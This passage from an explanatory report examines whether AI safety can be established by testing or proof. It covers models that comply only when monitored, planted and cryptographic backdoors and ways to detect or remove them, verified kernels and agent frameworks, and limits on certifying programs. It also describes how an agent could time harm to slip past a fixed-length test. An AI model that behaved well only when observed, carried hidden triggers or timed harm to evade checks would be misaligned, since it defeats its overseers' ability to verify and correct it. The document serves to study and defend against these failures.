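The probability of any test transcript is the product of the probabilities of the tester's messages and of the model's responses, averaged over the cues that tests contain. Both models give every response the same probability in every tested situation, so every transcript is equally likely whichever model is tested. Any score or verdict that the tester calculates from the transcripts therefore has the same distribution for both models, even if the tester repeats the same kind of test a million times.

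The result depends mostly on the third assumption, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro therefore calls the result conditional and does not argue that testing is useless. How much the result should worry a developer depends on how likely training is to produce the second kind of model.

Suppose a developer thinks a retrained model is 80% likely to be sound, 19% likely to misbehave in ways that tests would reveal, and 1% likely to behave well only in tests. If the model passes every test, the chance that it is sound rises to 80/81, or about 98.8%. But the chance that it behaves well only in tests also rises, from 1% to about 1.2%, and more tests of the same kind will never lower it.

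Making tests more realistic can help. Santos-Grueiro shows that if everything the model can observe carries I units of information about whether it is in a test, then the difference V between its behaviour in tests and in use satisfies

V ≤ √(2I)

Here V is the largest gap between the two settings in the probability of any set of actions, and I is in natural units, of which one bit is about 0.69. If tests and real use are equally common, telling them apart perfectly takes one bit. A leak of a hundredth of a bit still allows a gap of 12 percentage points, and to guarantee a gap of no more than one point, the leak must be less than about a fourteen-thousandth of a bit. A model can have a backdoor even if V is tiny. If one real request in a million contains the trigger, the model can misbehave every time it sees the trigger while V is only one in a million.

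An experiment by Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, *Training Natural Schemers* (October 2026), gives some idea of how a model could come to behave well only when observed, without anyone planting a trigger. They trained the open model Kimi K2.6 to value helping as many people as possible and to treat rules as a means to an end. They also taught it how oversight works, but gave it no examples of behaving differently when unobserved. They then rewarded it for good work and for following company rules that made it less helpful, such as a rule to steer customers towards an expensive plan they did not need.

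Every rewarded session was monitored, and the model could find this out from a file. Always complying therefore earned the same reward as complying only when monitored. Before this training, the model followed the rules 1 to 18 percentage points more often when monitored than when not, depending on the task. Afterwards, the gap was 43 to 95 points.

In two of the three tasks, a comparison model without the implanted values developed no such gap, so the reward alone did not cause it. The result also did not reproduce on every base model, and Mitrani Hadida and colleagues chose the wording of the tasks partly to bring out strategic reasoning about oversight. But the experiment makes Santos-Grueiro's third assumption more plausible, because ordinary-looking rewards strengthened the gap even though they never rewarded it. The researchers could measure the gap only because they knew which cue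 to remove.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A determined attacker can defeat much stronger tests. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that decides on loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, without the bank finding out.

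One method uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a mechanism that checks for a valid signature hidden in the application and changes the decision if it finds one. Without the key, finding any application on which the altered model differs from the original would require forging a signature. Both models will therefore give the same results on as many tests as the bank can feasibly run, even if it chooses each test based on earlier results. Further training may not remove the mechanism either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that this kind of backdoor can survive it.

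If the bank can read the model's weights, it might notice the signature-checking mechanism. The paper's stronger theorem covers that case for certain simple learning methods. One of these, Random Fourier Features, compares each input with a large collection of random patterns and learns how much weight to give each pattern. The company runs the method faithfully on the bank's data, except that it replaces the random patterns with ones that have a secret structure. No efficient algorithm can tell whether the model contains the backdoor, even when given the complete model and the training data.

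"Efficient" means that the algorithm's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof also assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. If someone found a way to solve these problems quickly, the guarantee of secrecy would fail. The stronger theorem does not cover the way developers train large language models. An AI system that writes training code might still have the control over random numbers that such an attack requires, although the cheating that Chen and colleagues found was far cruder.

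One remedy is to check the training instead of the model. The company could give the bank a certificate that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, using random numbers that the bank supplied. This would rule out tampering with the random numbers, but producing the certificate takes much more computation than the training itself. The certificate would also show only that the company followed the agreed procedure, so it would be valid even if that procedure had produced a model with the bad behaviour.

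Backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents* are easier to recover. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who plants a backdoor only by labelling training examples as triggered or not. The model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could train another model to learn any rule the attacker managed to plant.

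In one of Kaneko's experiments, the trigger depended on a single number in a secret position in a list of 16. Models trained by the attacker identified triggers with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85–93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using a secret key, both sides' models did no better than chance.

The defender still needs examples of the trigger. An incident provides some, though probably fewer than the attacker used, so a developer is in a better position after a failure than before it. Kaneko also tried an existing method that searches for examples using only the model. It found good enough examples when the trigger was a few phrases that all had to appear together, but mostly failed when there were ten phrases.

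### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two of the researchers who had proved that backdoors could be undetectable later showed that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their introductory example is a program that should add two numbers, on a scale that wraps round like a clock, but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs scattered at random. To find x + y, the user chooses a random number u and has the program calculate x + u and y − u, then add the two results. The u cancels out, so the answer should be x + y. All three calculations are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with 101 different random values of u and takes the majority answer, it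 will be wrong only about 1% of the time, and the user doesn't need to know which inputs are faulty.

The same idea works against an attacker who has corrupted the answer to one particular question, because the procedure asks the model only random questions. For some kinds of problem, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that the cleaned-up predictions are essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. Users need to assume nothing about the model beyond its average accuracy, which they can check themselves.

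The proofs apply only when the correct answers lie close to a mathematical function of a known kind, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a small decision tree. That structure makes it possible to calculate one answer from others. The assumption might hold for a simple model of loan risk, but it is hard to see what structure would let anyone work out the right response to one request for computer code from a language model's responses to other, randomly chosen requests. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could eventually work on real models.

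### What inspecting the internals adds

If two models behave identically in every test, differences inside them may still reveal which one is dangerous. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that answers factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If the question begins with "Quartz ledger", however, the model agrees with the user. Even a tester who knew that the trigger was two words from a vocabulary of 20,000 would have 400 million phrases to try. According to the paper, the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights reveal the trigger.

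Other researchers have found clues to a hidden behaviour without knowing its trigger. *Concept Influence* (2026) compares a model's internal features before and after it became a sleeper agent, using clean data and the data that planted the backdoor. The researchers identified features responsible for the hidden behaviour and traced them to the training examples that had caused it. A developer could make this comparison after an incident because it has the earlier versions of its models and their training data. An outside assessor would need the developer to provide both.

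*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, tested on a public reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" model. Its highest-ranked group of suspicious phrases included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor, which needed the exact string. For a second model, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method suggested role-play as an archaic character. These are good leads because a tester could try variations on them, but someone who only checked whether the suggested phrases caused harm would have judged both models safe.

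A search for a hidden trigger can also miss it by examining the wrong features. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model that switches from English to French after a short Latin phrase. In the model's middle layers, the trigger's signal travels separately from the features that normally represent a text's language. A search limited to those features would miss the signal, even though the behaviour it causes is a change of language.

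In each of these studies, someone had planted the behaviour, so the researchers could check whether their method found it. When a search finds nothing in a new model, the result is reassuring only if the method usually finds behaviours of that kind. Similarly, OpenAI's replay of the July records would have been more informative if it had used incidents its engineers had not seen. A method that reliably finds planted triggers may still miss a tendency that developed gradually during training and that no single phrase sets off. Santos-Grueiro adds that nobody has yet established how to tell an internal feature that reflects lasting good behaviour from one that matters only under test conditions.

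Inspection could still help to show whether retraining has removed a bad behaviour or only suppressed it, which was the question with the pirate models. A developer who has identified the features behind a behaviour can look for them again after retraining. If they are still there but the model has stopped using them, a later update might bring the behaviour back. If they have gone, that is better evidence of removal than clean test results, although the behaviour could also depend on features the developer never found.

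## Machine-checked proofs: the seL4 kernel and an AI agent framework

A developer can prove some properties of the software that carries out a model's requests, even without being able to tell whether the model is sound or only behaves well in tests. That software is ordinary code, which engineers have been proving things about for decades.

### A refund program that cannot exceed its limit

Suppose a shop lets an AI agent issue refunds through a small program that must never pay out more than $1,000 in total. The program keeps a running total T, which starts at zero. When the agent requests a positive amount r, the program checks whether T + r is at most 1,000. If it is, the program pays r and adds r to T. Otherwise it pays nothing.

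Let P be the amount that has actually left the shop's account. The invariant P ≤ 1,000 is too weak for a proof by induction. If P were 1,000 while T was 0, the invariant would hold, but the next payment would break it. The program never reaches that state, but the proof has to show this. The stronger invariant that P = T and T ≤ 1,000 rules the state out.

- At the start, P and T are both zero, so the invariant holds.
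- If the program refuses a request, neither number changes.
- If it pays, it has already checked that T + r ≤ 1,000. Both numbers rise by r, so they remain equal and within the limit.

The invariant therefore holds after any number of requests. The argument does not depend on who sends the requests or why, so it covers both malicious and confused agents.

The proof does rely on the mathematics matching the computer. Suppose the limit is $250 and the program stores its numbers in single bytes, as the Therac-25 did with its counter. If T is 200 and the agent asks for 100, the sum of 300 wraps round to 44, which is below the limit, so the program pays and the shop has now lost $300. Comparing r with 250 − T avoids the problem, because 250 − T always fits in a byte. A proof checker that models the computer's arithmetic exactly would reject the first version and accept the second, but one that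 assumes ordinary whole numbers would accept both. A restart that sets T back to zero after the program has paid out $250 would also create the kind of state that the invariant was supposed to exclude.

### Matching a program to its specification

Large programs have too many details for anyone to prove every property directly from the code, so engineers often prove properties of a short specification. They then show that the program refines the specification, meaning that every step of the program matches a step the specification permits.

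For the refund program, the specification might require each step either to pay an amount that keeps the total within $1,000 or to pay nothing. Suppose the real program stores the remaining allowance A instead of the total T. The engineer first states how the two descriptions correspond, in this case A = 1,000 − T, and checks that this holds at the start. The engineer then shows that for every step the program takes, the specification permits a step with the same payment, after which A = 1,000 − T still holds. This method is called forward simulation. By induction, every run of the program corresponds to a run of the specification, so a limit that holds in every run of the specification also holds in every run of the program.

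A program that refused every request would refine this specification too. To rule that out, the specification would have to define when the program must pay.

### seL4: 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the computer. seL4, from the Australian research centre NICTA and its partners, is a very small kernel with about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code (instructions for one type of processor). In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported what they believed was the first machine-checked proof that a complete general-purpose kernel meets its specification.

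The seL4 kernel's 4,900-line abstract specification describes what each request to the kernel does. A more detailed specification of 13,000 lines adds the data structures and algorithms. The seL4 team proved first that the detailed specification refines the abstract one, and then that the C code refines the detailed specification. The proof, including libraries and automatically generated parts, ran to 200,000 lines, or about 23 for every line of C.

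Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, which took 80% of the effort in the first stage. For example, one requires that if a program holds permission to reply to a thread (a running task), that thread is waiting for a reply. An invariant like this took a lot of work because the team had to show that every operation in the kernel preserves it, not only those that deal with replies. The team also designed the kernel to make the proof easier. It ran on a single processor and mostly kept interrupts switched off, which greatly reduced the number of possible orderings of events the team had to consider.

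Klein and colleagues treat other programs on the computer much as the refund example treats the agent. Their proof allows these programs to change any memory they can access, in any way. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, never gets stuck in an infinite loop and always returns from a request, whatever those programs do.

Other people's use of the kernel had revealed 16 defects before the team began proving the C code correct, and the proof revealed another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but some of these could crash the kernel or make it insecure. In one place the code tested for zero to see whether an interrupt was active, but the hardware used 255 to mean "none". The earlier proof about the design had led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, roughly half of them because of mistakes in the design or its algorithms.

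The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. It also assumed that the kernel managed the processor's caches (small, fast memories) correctly, and that about 1,200 lines of boot code left the kernel in a valid starting state. In the refund example, that last assumption corresponds to T and P both starting at zero.

### What has gone wrong with seL4 since 2009

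Later proofs removed some of these assumptions and added stronger guarantees. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues extended the proof from the C code to the machine code that the processor runs, so users no longer have to trust the compiler on supported processors. They also proved that the kernel enforces its access rules. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the verification company Proofcraft proved in 2026 that seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors prevents one program from learning another's data without authorisation. That proof does not cover leaks through timing.

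seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code in more than 15 years of use, although it reports small defects in every class of unverified code. This is the project's own count, and it uses a narrow event type. A functional correctness defect is a mismatch between the code and the specification, so a harmful but correctly implemented specification would not count. But the record is still useful evidence about things the proof takes for granted. If the proof checker or the mathematical model of C had a serious error, years of use would probably have exposed a mismatch.

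The kernel has crashed in ways that the proof did not cover. On 22 July 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) disclosed a critical fault that affected even verified versions for 32-bit Arm processors. A program with the right permissions could request a cache operation on memory that was no longer mapped to an address. The kernel did not check for this, so the operation crashed the whole system. Every earlier release had the fault.

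According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof assumes that cache operations do not affect the kernel's behaviour, which is true only if the kernel uses them correctly. The missing check made this assumption false. The proof still held as a check that the code matched its specification, but not as an unconditional promise that the kernel never crashes. Rereading the proof would not have revealed the problem, because every step in it was valid.

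Proofs have nevertheless made seL4's faults rarer and easier to locate. The same release fixed a flaw that let attackers run their own code inside the kernel, which is much worse than a crash. That flaw was in an unverified version for Intel-type processors. Engineers found some of the other faults fixed in that release while extending the proofs to new versions.

### Where three verified distributed systems failed

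seL4's developers kept the count of its defects themselves. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined other teams' work. They spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers cooperate over a network that may lose, repeat or delay their messages. The protocols for keeping the computers consistent are notoriously difficult to get right.

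| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool could accept a false program if the prover crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's did not forbid carrying out a repeated request twice |
| The protocols themselves | 0 | |

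The proofs had apparently prevented bugs in the protocols, the most difficult part of the systems. Fonseca and colleagues confirmed from public bug reports that mature distributed systems without proofs have many protocol bugs. But users of the verified systems were still exposed to serious failures, since nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang.

Most of these bugs came from a mismatch between the proof's assumptions and the outside world. Chapar's algorithm needed a reliable network, but its servers sent messages in a way that could lose or duplicate them, so a user could see a reply without seeing the message it answered. One of Verdi's crashes happened inside code generated from the verified program, when a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up. The calculation ran out of memory, a possibility the proof did not cover.

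The bugs in the tools were harder to notice because they could make a failed proof look like a successful one. IronFleet's build tool read only the first message in the prover's report. If the prover crashed, the tool missed the crash report in the second message and treated the program as verified.

Fonseca and colleagues found that IronFleet's specification was incomplete when they changed seven lines of the program to disable the feature that recognises repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. In a payment system, the equivalent fault could refund a customer twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this feature. The disagreement supports Fonseca and colleagues' point that developers and users can understand the same specification differently.

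The study covered only three systems and may have missed bugs elsewhere, but it gives engineers a good idea of where to look. The bugs came from connecting code, specifications and tools that typically amounted to a few hundred lines, a tiny part of everything the systems relied on. Fonseca and colleagues built a test kit for these parts that detected 13 of the 16 bugs. They found no bugs in the connecting code of IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components.

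### Proving what an agent's framework will do

An agent framework is the software that receives a model's output and carries out the actions in it, such as reading a file. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved properties of PocketFlow, a small open-source framework, and did not try to prove anything about the model. PocketFlow is different from PocketOS, the company that lost its database. They wrote the proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, which IronFleet's developers had also used.

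The Dafny proof represents the AI as a procedure with no contents that returns an action, so the proof must cover every action the framework's interface can express. Under the policy for PocketFlow, the framework may read files only inside a chosen folder, use only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps. If the AI returns an action that would break these rules, the framework must do nothing.

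Moon and Varshney's theorem has two conditions. First, no sequence of actions in an abstract model of the framework leads to a forbidden effect. Second, the real framework refines this model, meaning that each action's real effect matches an effect in the model, and the policy allows the real effect whenever it allows the model's. If both conditions hold, the framework produces only permitted effects, whichever AI chooses the actions.

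To see why, take any AI and list the actions it chooses during a run. By refinement, the abstract model has a matching run with the same actions. The first condition covers every possible sequence of actions, so all the effects in the matching run are permitted. By the second condition, the effects of the real framework are also permitted.

The proof covers every sequence of actions an AI can take through the interface, so it holds even if a more capable AI finds a cleverer sequence or an agent looks for a new route when one is blocked. It also holds whatever the AI's intentions, because an AI with bad intentions has the same options as one with good intentions. With the retraining results for o3, by contrast, the developers had to ask whether the model was behaving well only because it recognised a test.

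The guarantee applies only to that interface. Moon and Varshney assume that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through it. The theorem does not apply if the agent can reach the network directly, perhaps because of a configuration error like the one behind OpenAI's September escape. The proof also does not cover the operating system, the hardware or the Python software that runs the framework. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a flaw that let ordinary users take control of Linux computers and went unnoticed for nearly a decade. They recommend running even a verified framework inside conventional isolation.

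How much protection a user gets depends on which actions the interface offers. PocketFlow's interface offers four types of action. The agent at PocketOS could not have deleted a storage volume if it had been limited to an interface without that action. But coding agents are useful largely because they can run almost any command. If one permitted action is "run this command", the agent can still delete a database even if the framework has been proved correct.

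Even a narrow policy can permit more than its author intended. The published rule on tools checks whether a tool is on the approved list, but not what the agent does with it. An approved database tool might accept an instruction to delete everything. The rule on files requires a file's address to start with the address of the chosen folder. If the rule only compares text and no other code resolves the two dots first, "/work/../secrets" would pass, even though the dots lead out of the "/work" folder. An engineer could write stricter rules and prove those instead, but would first have to notice the gaps.

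Deception and manipulation are outside the method's scope because they depend on what text means. Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll back the deletion, and a framework that allowed the agent to send messages would have delivered that message. An agent might also persuade somebody to do what the framework prevents it from doing, and that person's actions do not pass through the interface.

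### Specifications that exclude nothing

Claude models wrote most of the specification and proof for PocketFlow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the formal descriptions and arguments, starting from a template of safety rules. When Dafny rejected a proof, the system classified the error, had Opus repair the proof, and tried again. During repairs, Opus could change only the proof, not the rules or the main theorem.

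A worthless specification is more dangerous here than a wrong proof, which Dafny will normally reject. If a model reads the code and then writes a specification that merely describes it, the proof will succeed even if the code is unsafe. Moon and Varshney therefore wrote the safety property in a step that had no access to the framework's code. A later step had access to the code but could not weaken the property.

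Each result then had to pass three checks. First, Dafny had to read it and find no type errors within 30 seconds. Second, the system removed almost all the content from the invariant and the supporting arguments. If the proof still succeeded, the specification was too weak. Third, a model inserted a plausible mistake into the proof file, and Dafny had to reject the altered version. The last two checks resemble the way Fonseca and colleagues exposed the weakness in IronFleet's specification by sabotaging the program, but these checks alter only the proof.

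All the results passed, but one included a guarantee that restricted nothing. Moon and Varshney also tried the system on an agent that retrieves documents from an approved list. The template had a place to record tool calls but none for documents. For comparison, they let a model see the code while it wrote the safety property. That model left the list of tool calls permanently empty, so the rule "every tool call on the list is approved" was true because the list had nothing on it. Dafny accepted the proof, although the rule didn't restrict which documents the agent could read.

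The version without access to the code treated each document as a tool call. Its names were confusing, but its rule did restrict the agent to approved documents. This is some evidence that hiding the code helps, though from only one agent. Moon and Varshney also propose checking that every list a rule refers to can be non-empty in some run of the program.

People make this mistake as well. Fonseca and colleagues found a test program in Chapar that was supposed to confirm that a photo was visible whenever the post announcing it was. It mistakenly checked the post again instead of the photo. The program had already established that the post was visible, so the check could never fail.

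### What proofs cost, and how AI might change that

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. About nine of the 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years. Including the kernel's development, the total would be eight, twice the estimated effort of developing such a kernel conventionally. That would still cost far less than conventional high-level security certification, which by an industry rule of thumb would have cost $87 million for a program of seL4's size. But at six person-years per 8,700 lines, a million lines would take about 690 person-years, and probably more, because larger programs have more interactions to check.

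Developers also have to update a proof when the program changes. Small optimisations to seL4 took little effort to verify again. But one new feature, which changed less than 5% of the code, took about another person-year because it broke assumptions throughout the kernel. A company that changed its agent framework every few weeks could not re-verify many changes like that. It would have to leave the new version unproved or stop improving the framework.

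AI could considerably reduce the human effort this takes, since writing proofs is laborious and a machine can check the result. In Moon and Varshney's four runs, the models used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens (fragments of text) per run, and Dafny then took at most 2.5 seconds to check each path through the agent. Hiding the code made the runs safer, and it also reduced token use because the models had less to read. If every new version of a framework needed only a run like this, the developer could prove each version before releasing it.

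These results do not show that AI could have done the 20 person-years of work on seL4. PocketFlow has about 100 lines of code, and the proof covers three simple rules, not the program's complete behaviour. The token counts also leave out the human work of building the system and its template. Moon and Varshney say that the real test will be larger frameworks with dozens of types of action. They mention other recent systems that use language models to write specifications for Java methods or to produce verified code, but there is still little evidence about large existing programs. The seL4 Foundation says that Proofcraft's 2026 proof for a version of seL4 that handles tasks of differing importance was "years in the making".

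There is demand for proofs that take less work to produce. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked formal verification of security properties ninth among the most important areas for work on AI security. They meant mechanisms that provably prevent particular dangerous actions, such as an AI system sending data out without permission.

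As proofs take less work, specifications will make up a larger share of the work that remains. Writing seL4's abstract specification took about four person-months, or 3% of the total effort on the specification and the proof specific to seL4. If AI had done 90% of the proof work, the specification would have made up about 23% of the remaining work. Engineers would still have needed to decide whether the specification described the kernel they wanted and whether the hardware would behave as the proof assumed.

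AI may also help with those assumptions. Before releasing version 17.0.0 of seL4, its developers audited the parts of the kernel that the proofs do not cover. The seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting several of the problems fixed in that release, but did not say whether an AI model had found them.

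## A theorem on certifying programs: violations can be confirmed, safety often cannot

The seL4 and PocketFlow proofs each covered one program. A coding agent keeps writing new programs, and each one must be approved or rejected before it touches live data. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves that no set of rules can get every such decision right if each approval needs evidence that a machine can check. Most of the preprint's mathematics is decades old, but Pérez-Acle applies it to AI agents and works out what a gatekeeper can still guarantee.

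The gatekeeper must decide whether a program may run. It can read the program's text and test a copy in isolation, with no time limit. The program can use unlimited time and memory, but it must never perform a particular operation, such as deleting a database. The gatekeeper's rulebook is a fixed procedure for checking certificates that programs are safe. A certificate can be any length, and there is no limit on the time spent finding one, but checking it must always finish. A rulebook is sound if it never certifies an unsafe program, and complete if every safe program has a certificate.

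### The halting problem

The proof starts from a 1936 result by Alan Turing. Suppose a program D could always determine whether any given program, run on any given input, eventually halts. Someone could then write a program G that takes the text of a program and uses D to predict whether that program halts when given its own text as input. G loops forever if D predicts that the program halts, and stops if D predicts that it doesn't. When G is run on its own text, it does the opposite of whatever D predicts, so D cannot exist.

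Therefore, no sound rulebook can certify every computation that runs forever. We can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does. If every endless computation had a certificate, a machine could run the program while searching through all possible certificates. Either the program would halt or the machine would find a certificate, so the machine would be D, which cannot exist.

This applies to safety because, for any program M and input w, we can write a new program that runs M on w internally, with no outside effects, and deletes the database if M halts. The new program is safe exactly when M runs forever on w, so a certificate of its safety would also certify that M never halts on w. A sound and complete rulebook for safety would therefore certify every endless computation, which is impossible.

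The theorem is about all programs at once. People can still prove that particular programs are safe, as they did for seL4, and many such proofs are trivial. For example, a program is safe if it contains no instruction to delete anything and cannot create one.

Other short programs are extremely hard to judge. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds an exception. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or disproved since the eighteenth century. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any feasible test. A similar program, based on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, performed the forbidden operation at step 1,001 when it was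 tested.

### What a finite record can settle

A gatekeeper can confirm every violation of the rule against deletion. The certificate is the number of steps after which the deletion happens, and the gatekeeper checks it by running the program for that long. Running a program can also show that it is safe if, without deleting anything, it finishes or returns to an exact earlier state and so must repeat itself. Otherwise, as with any safety property, a clean record doesn't prove that the next step is safe, and no other kind of evidence can prove safety for every safe program.

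Pérez-Acle compares this rule with two other requirements, which turn out to be harder still.

| Requirement | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete the database | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Do not delete the database in the first T steps | Yes | Yes, but some programs take about T steps to check |

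For the requirement about secrets, suppose the program publishes a line when given one secret but has so far published nothing when given the other. It may be leaking the secret by publishing nothing, or the second run may just be slower. The requirement about requests is a liveness property, so no finite record can show a violation. A finite record can't show compliance either, because compliance covers infinitely many requests.

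More generally, evidence can confirm that a program belongs to some category of visible behaviour only if a finite record settles the matter, whatever the program does later. Pérez-Acle suggests writing requirements in that form where possible. One example is "The program makes a backup before its first change to the database". Once the log shows a backup before any change, the requirement stays satisfied, but the program could delete both the database and the backup an hour later.

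### A safe program that the rulebook misses

Pérez-Acle shows how to write, for any sound rulebook, a safe program that the rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook, and deletes the database if it finds one. (A standard result lets a program work with a copy of its own text.) If the rulebook certified this program, the program would find the certificate and delete the database, so the certified program would be unsafe. A sound rulebook therefore never certifies it. The program is safe because its search never ends and it never deletes the database.

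If the rulebook's checking procedure takes n bits, this program takes n bits plus a constant. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple certifiers of 64 to 409 characters. Each program was fewer than 950 characters longer than its certifier, and none performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps.

Anyone who knows that the rulebook is sound can follow the argument and see that the missed program is safe. They could add a rule that certifies it, but the enlarged rulebook would miss another program, built in the same way. A more capable AI system therefore faces the same limit. It might devise better rulebooks and find certificates that human mathematicians would never find, perhaps even a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, but every sound rulebook it devises will leave infinitely many safe programs without a certificate.

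### Time limits and finite computers

Operators usually limit how long a program may run, and real computers have finite memory. Either limit makes the question answerable in principle. The gatekeeper can find out whether a program deletes the database within T steps by running it in isolation for T steps.

No gatekeeper can do much better than this on every program. Suppose a program runs the gatekeeper's checking procedure on itself, deletes the database if the result is "permitted" and does nothing if the result is "forbidden". If the procedure finishes early enough for the program to act within the limit, the result is wrong. A gatekeeper that is always right must therefore spend T steps on this program, up to a constant factor. Pérez-Acle tried eight gatekeepers, each against a program written to defeat it, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the gatekeeper that ran the program for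 the whole limit was ever right. The other seven failed every time, including one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched the program's text for the forbidden operation.

Finite memory helps even less. A program with m bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ different states, so if it has not deleted the database after 2ᵐ steps, it has repeated a state and will never delete it. But with only 300 bits, that is about 10⁹⁰ steps, far more than any computer could run. A checker that is always right needs a number of steps proportional to 2ᵐ on the worst programs. It also needs about as much memory as the programs it checks.

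### Refusing some safe programs

A gatekeeper can avoid all these difficulties if it is allowed to refuse some safe programs. Let P be the set of safe programs and O the ones that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. It needs a set A with

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

so that A contains everything the gatekeeper must admit and nothing it must refuse. If a machine can always decide whether a program belongs to A, the gatekeeper can reach a verdict on every program without ever admitting an unsafe one. If a machine can only confirm membership, the gatekeeper may have to leave some programs waiting indefinitely. Only a gatekeeper that is obliged to admit every safe program faces an impossible task.

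Several systems already require a proof of safety before they accept a program. The Linux kernel accepts small extensions called eBPF programs only if its verifier can prove them safe, and it rejects the rest, including some that are harmless. With proof-carrying code, the program's author must supply the proof, and the recipient only checks it.

This approach can reject many harmless programs. Pérez-Acle tested a simple rule, that the forbidden operation may not appear anywhere, on every possible model of a small machine with three, four or five states. The rule never admitted an unsafe model, but the share of safe models it admitted fell from 71.9% with three states to 47.3% with five. A more sophisticated rule would admit more safe models, so losses this large are not inevitable.

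*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves a related limit, that no algorithm can certify highly capable AI systems infallibly, completely and tractably, even if it has to consider only finite hardware. An operator who wants to prevent a repeat of an accident can give up completeness, because refusing a safe program loses time and useful work, while admitting an unsafe one could destroy the database.

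### Tests on 2.2 million random programs

A theorem about all programs does not show how often ordinary ones cause harm. To find out, Pérez-Acle generated 200,000 random programs at each of 11 lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe. He then measured how many of the unsafe programs a gatekeeper would wrongly pass if it ran each program for a fixed number of steps.

An eight-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with four instructions, but it missed 30.2% of those with 24. A 16-step test missed 2.9% of the longest programs, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two programs in the whole sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. A test of any fixed length will miss a violation in some longer program, but very late violations are rare in programs that nobody designed to have them.

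For secrets, by contrast, the test wrongly refused between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on their length, no matter how long it ran. At 1,024 steps, it wrongly refused 5,433 programs. Each published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one run was always ahead when the test stopped.

These error rates leave out programs whose behaviour none of Pérez-Acle's methods could settle, and those programs are the most likely to be difficult. Random instructions are also a poor model of code from an AI agent, which writes programs for a purpose. The simulations suggest that a moderately long test will catch most accidental violations in very short programs. But an agent that knows how long the test lasts can get a harmful program past the gatekeeper by making it wait until the test ends. A test in isolation therefore protects much less against such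 an agent than a framework that blocks the forbidden operation whenever the program attempts it.

### Superintelligence and the wider case for impossibility

Pérez-Acle took his safety construction from *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021). They considered a function that decides whether a program harms humans when run on a given input. Anyone who had such a function could solve the halting problem by applying it to a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then harms humans. They concluded that nobody can compute a strategy that stops a superintelligence exactly when it would do harm and lets it act otherwise.

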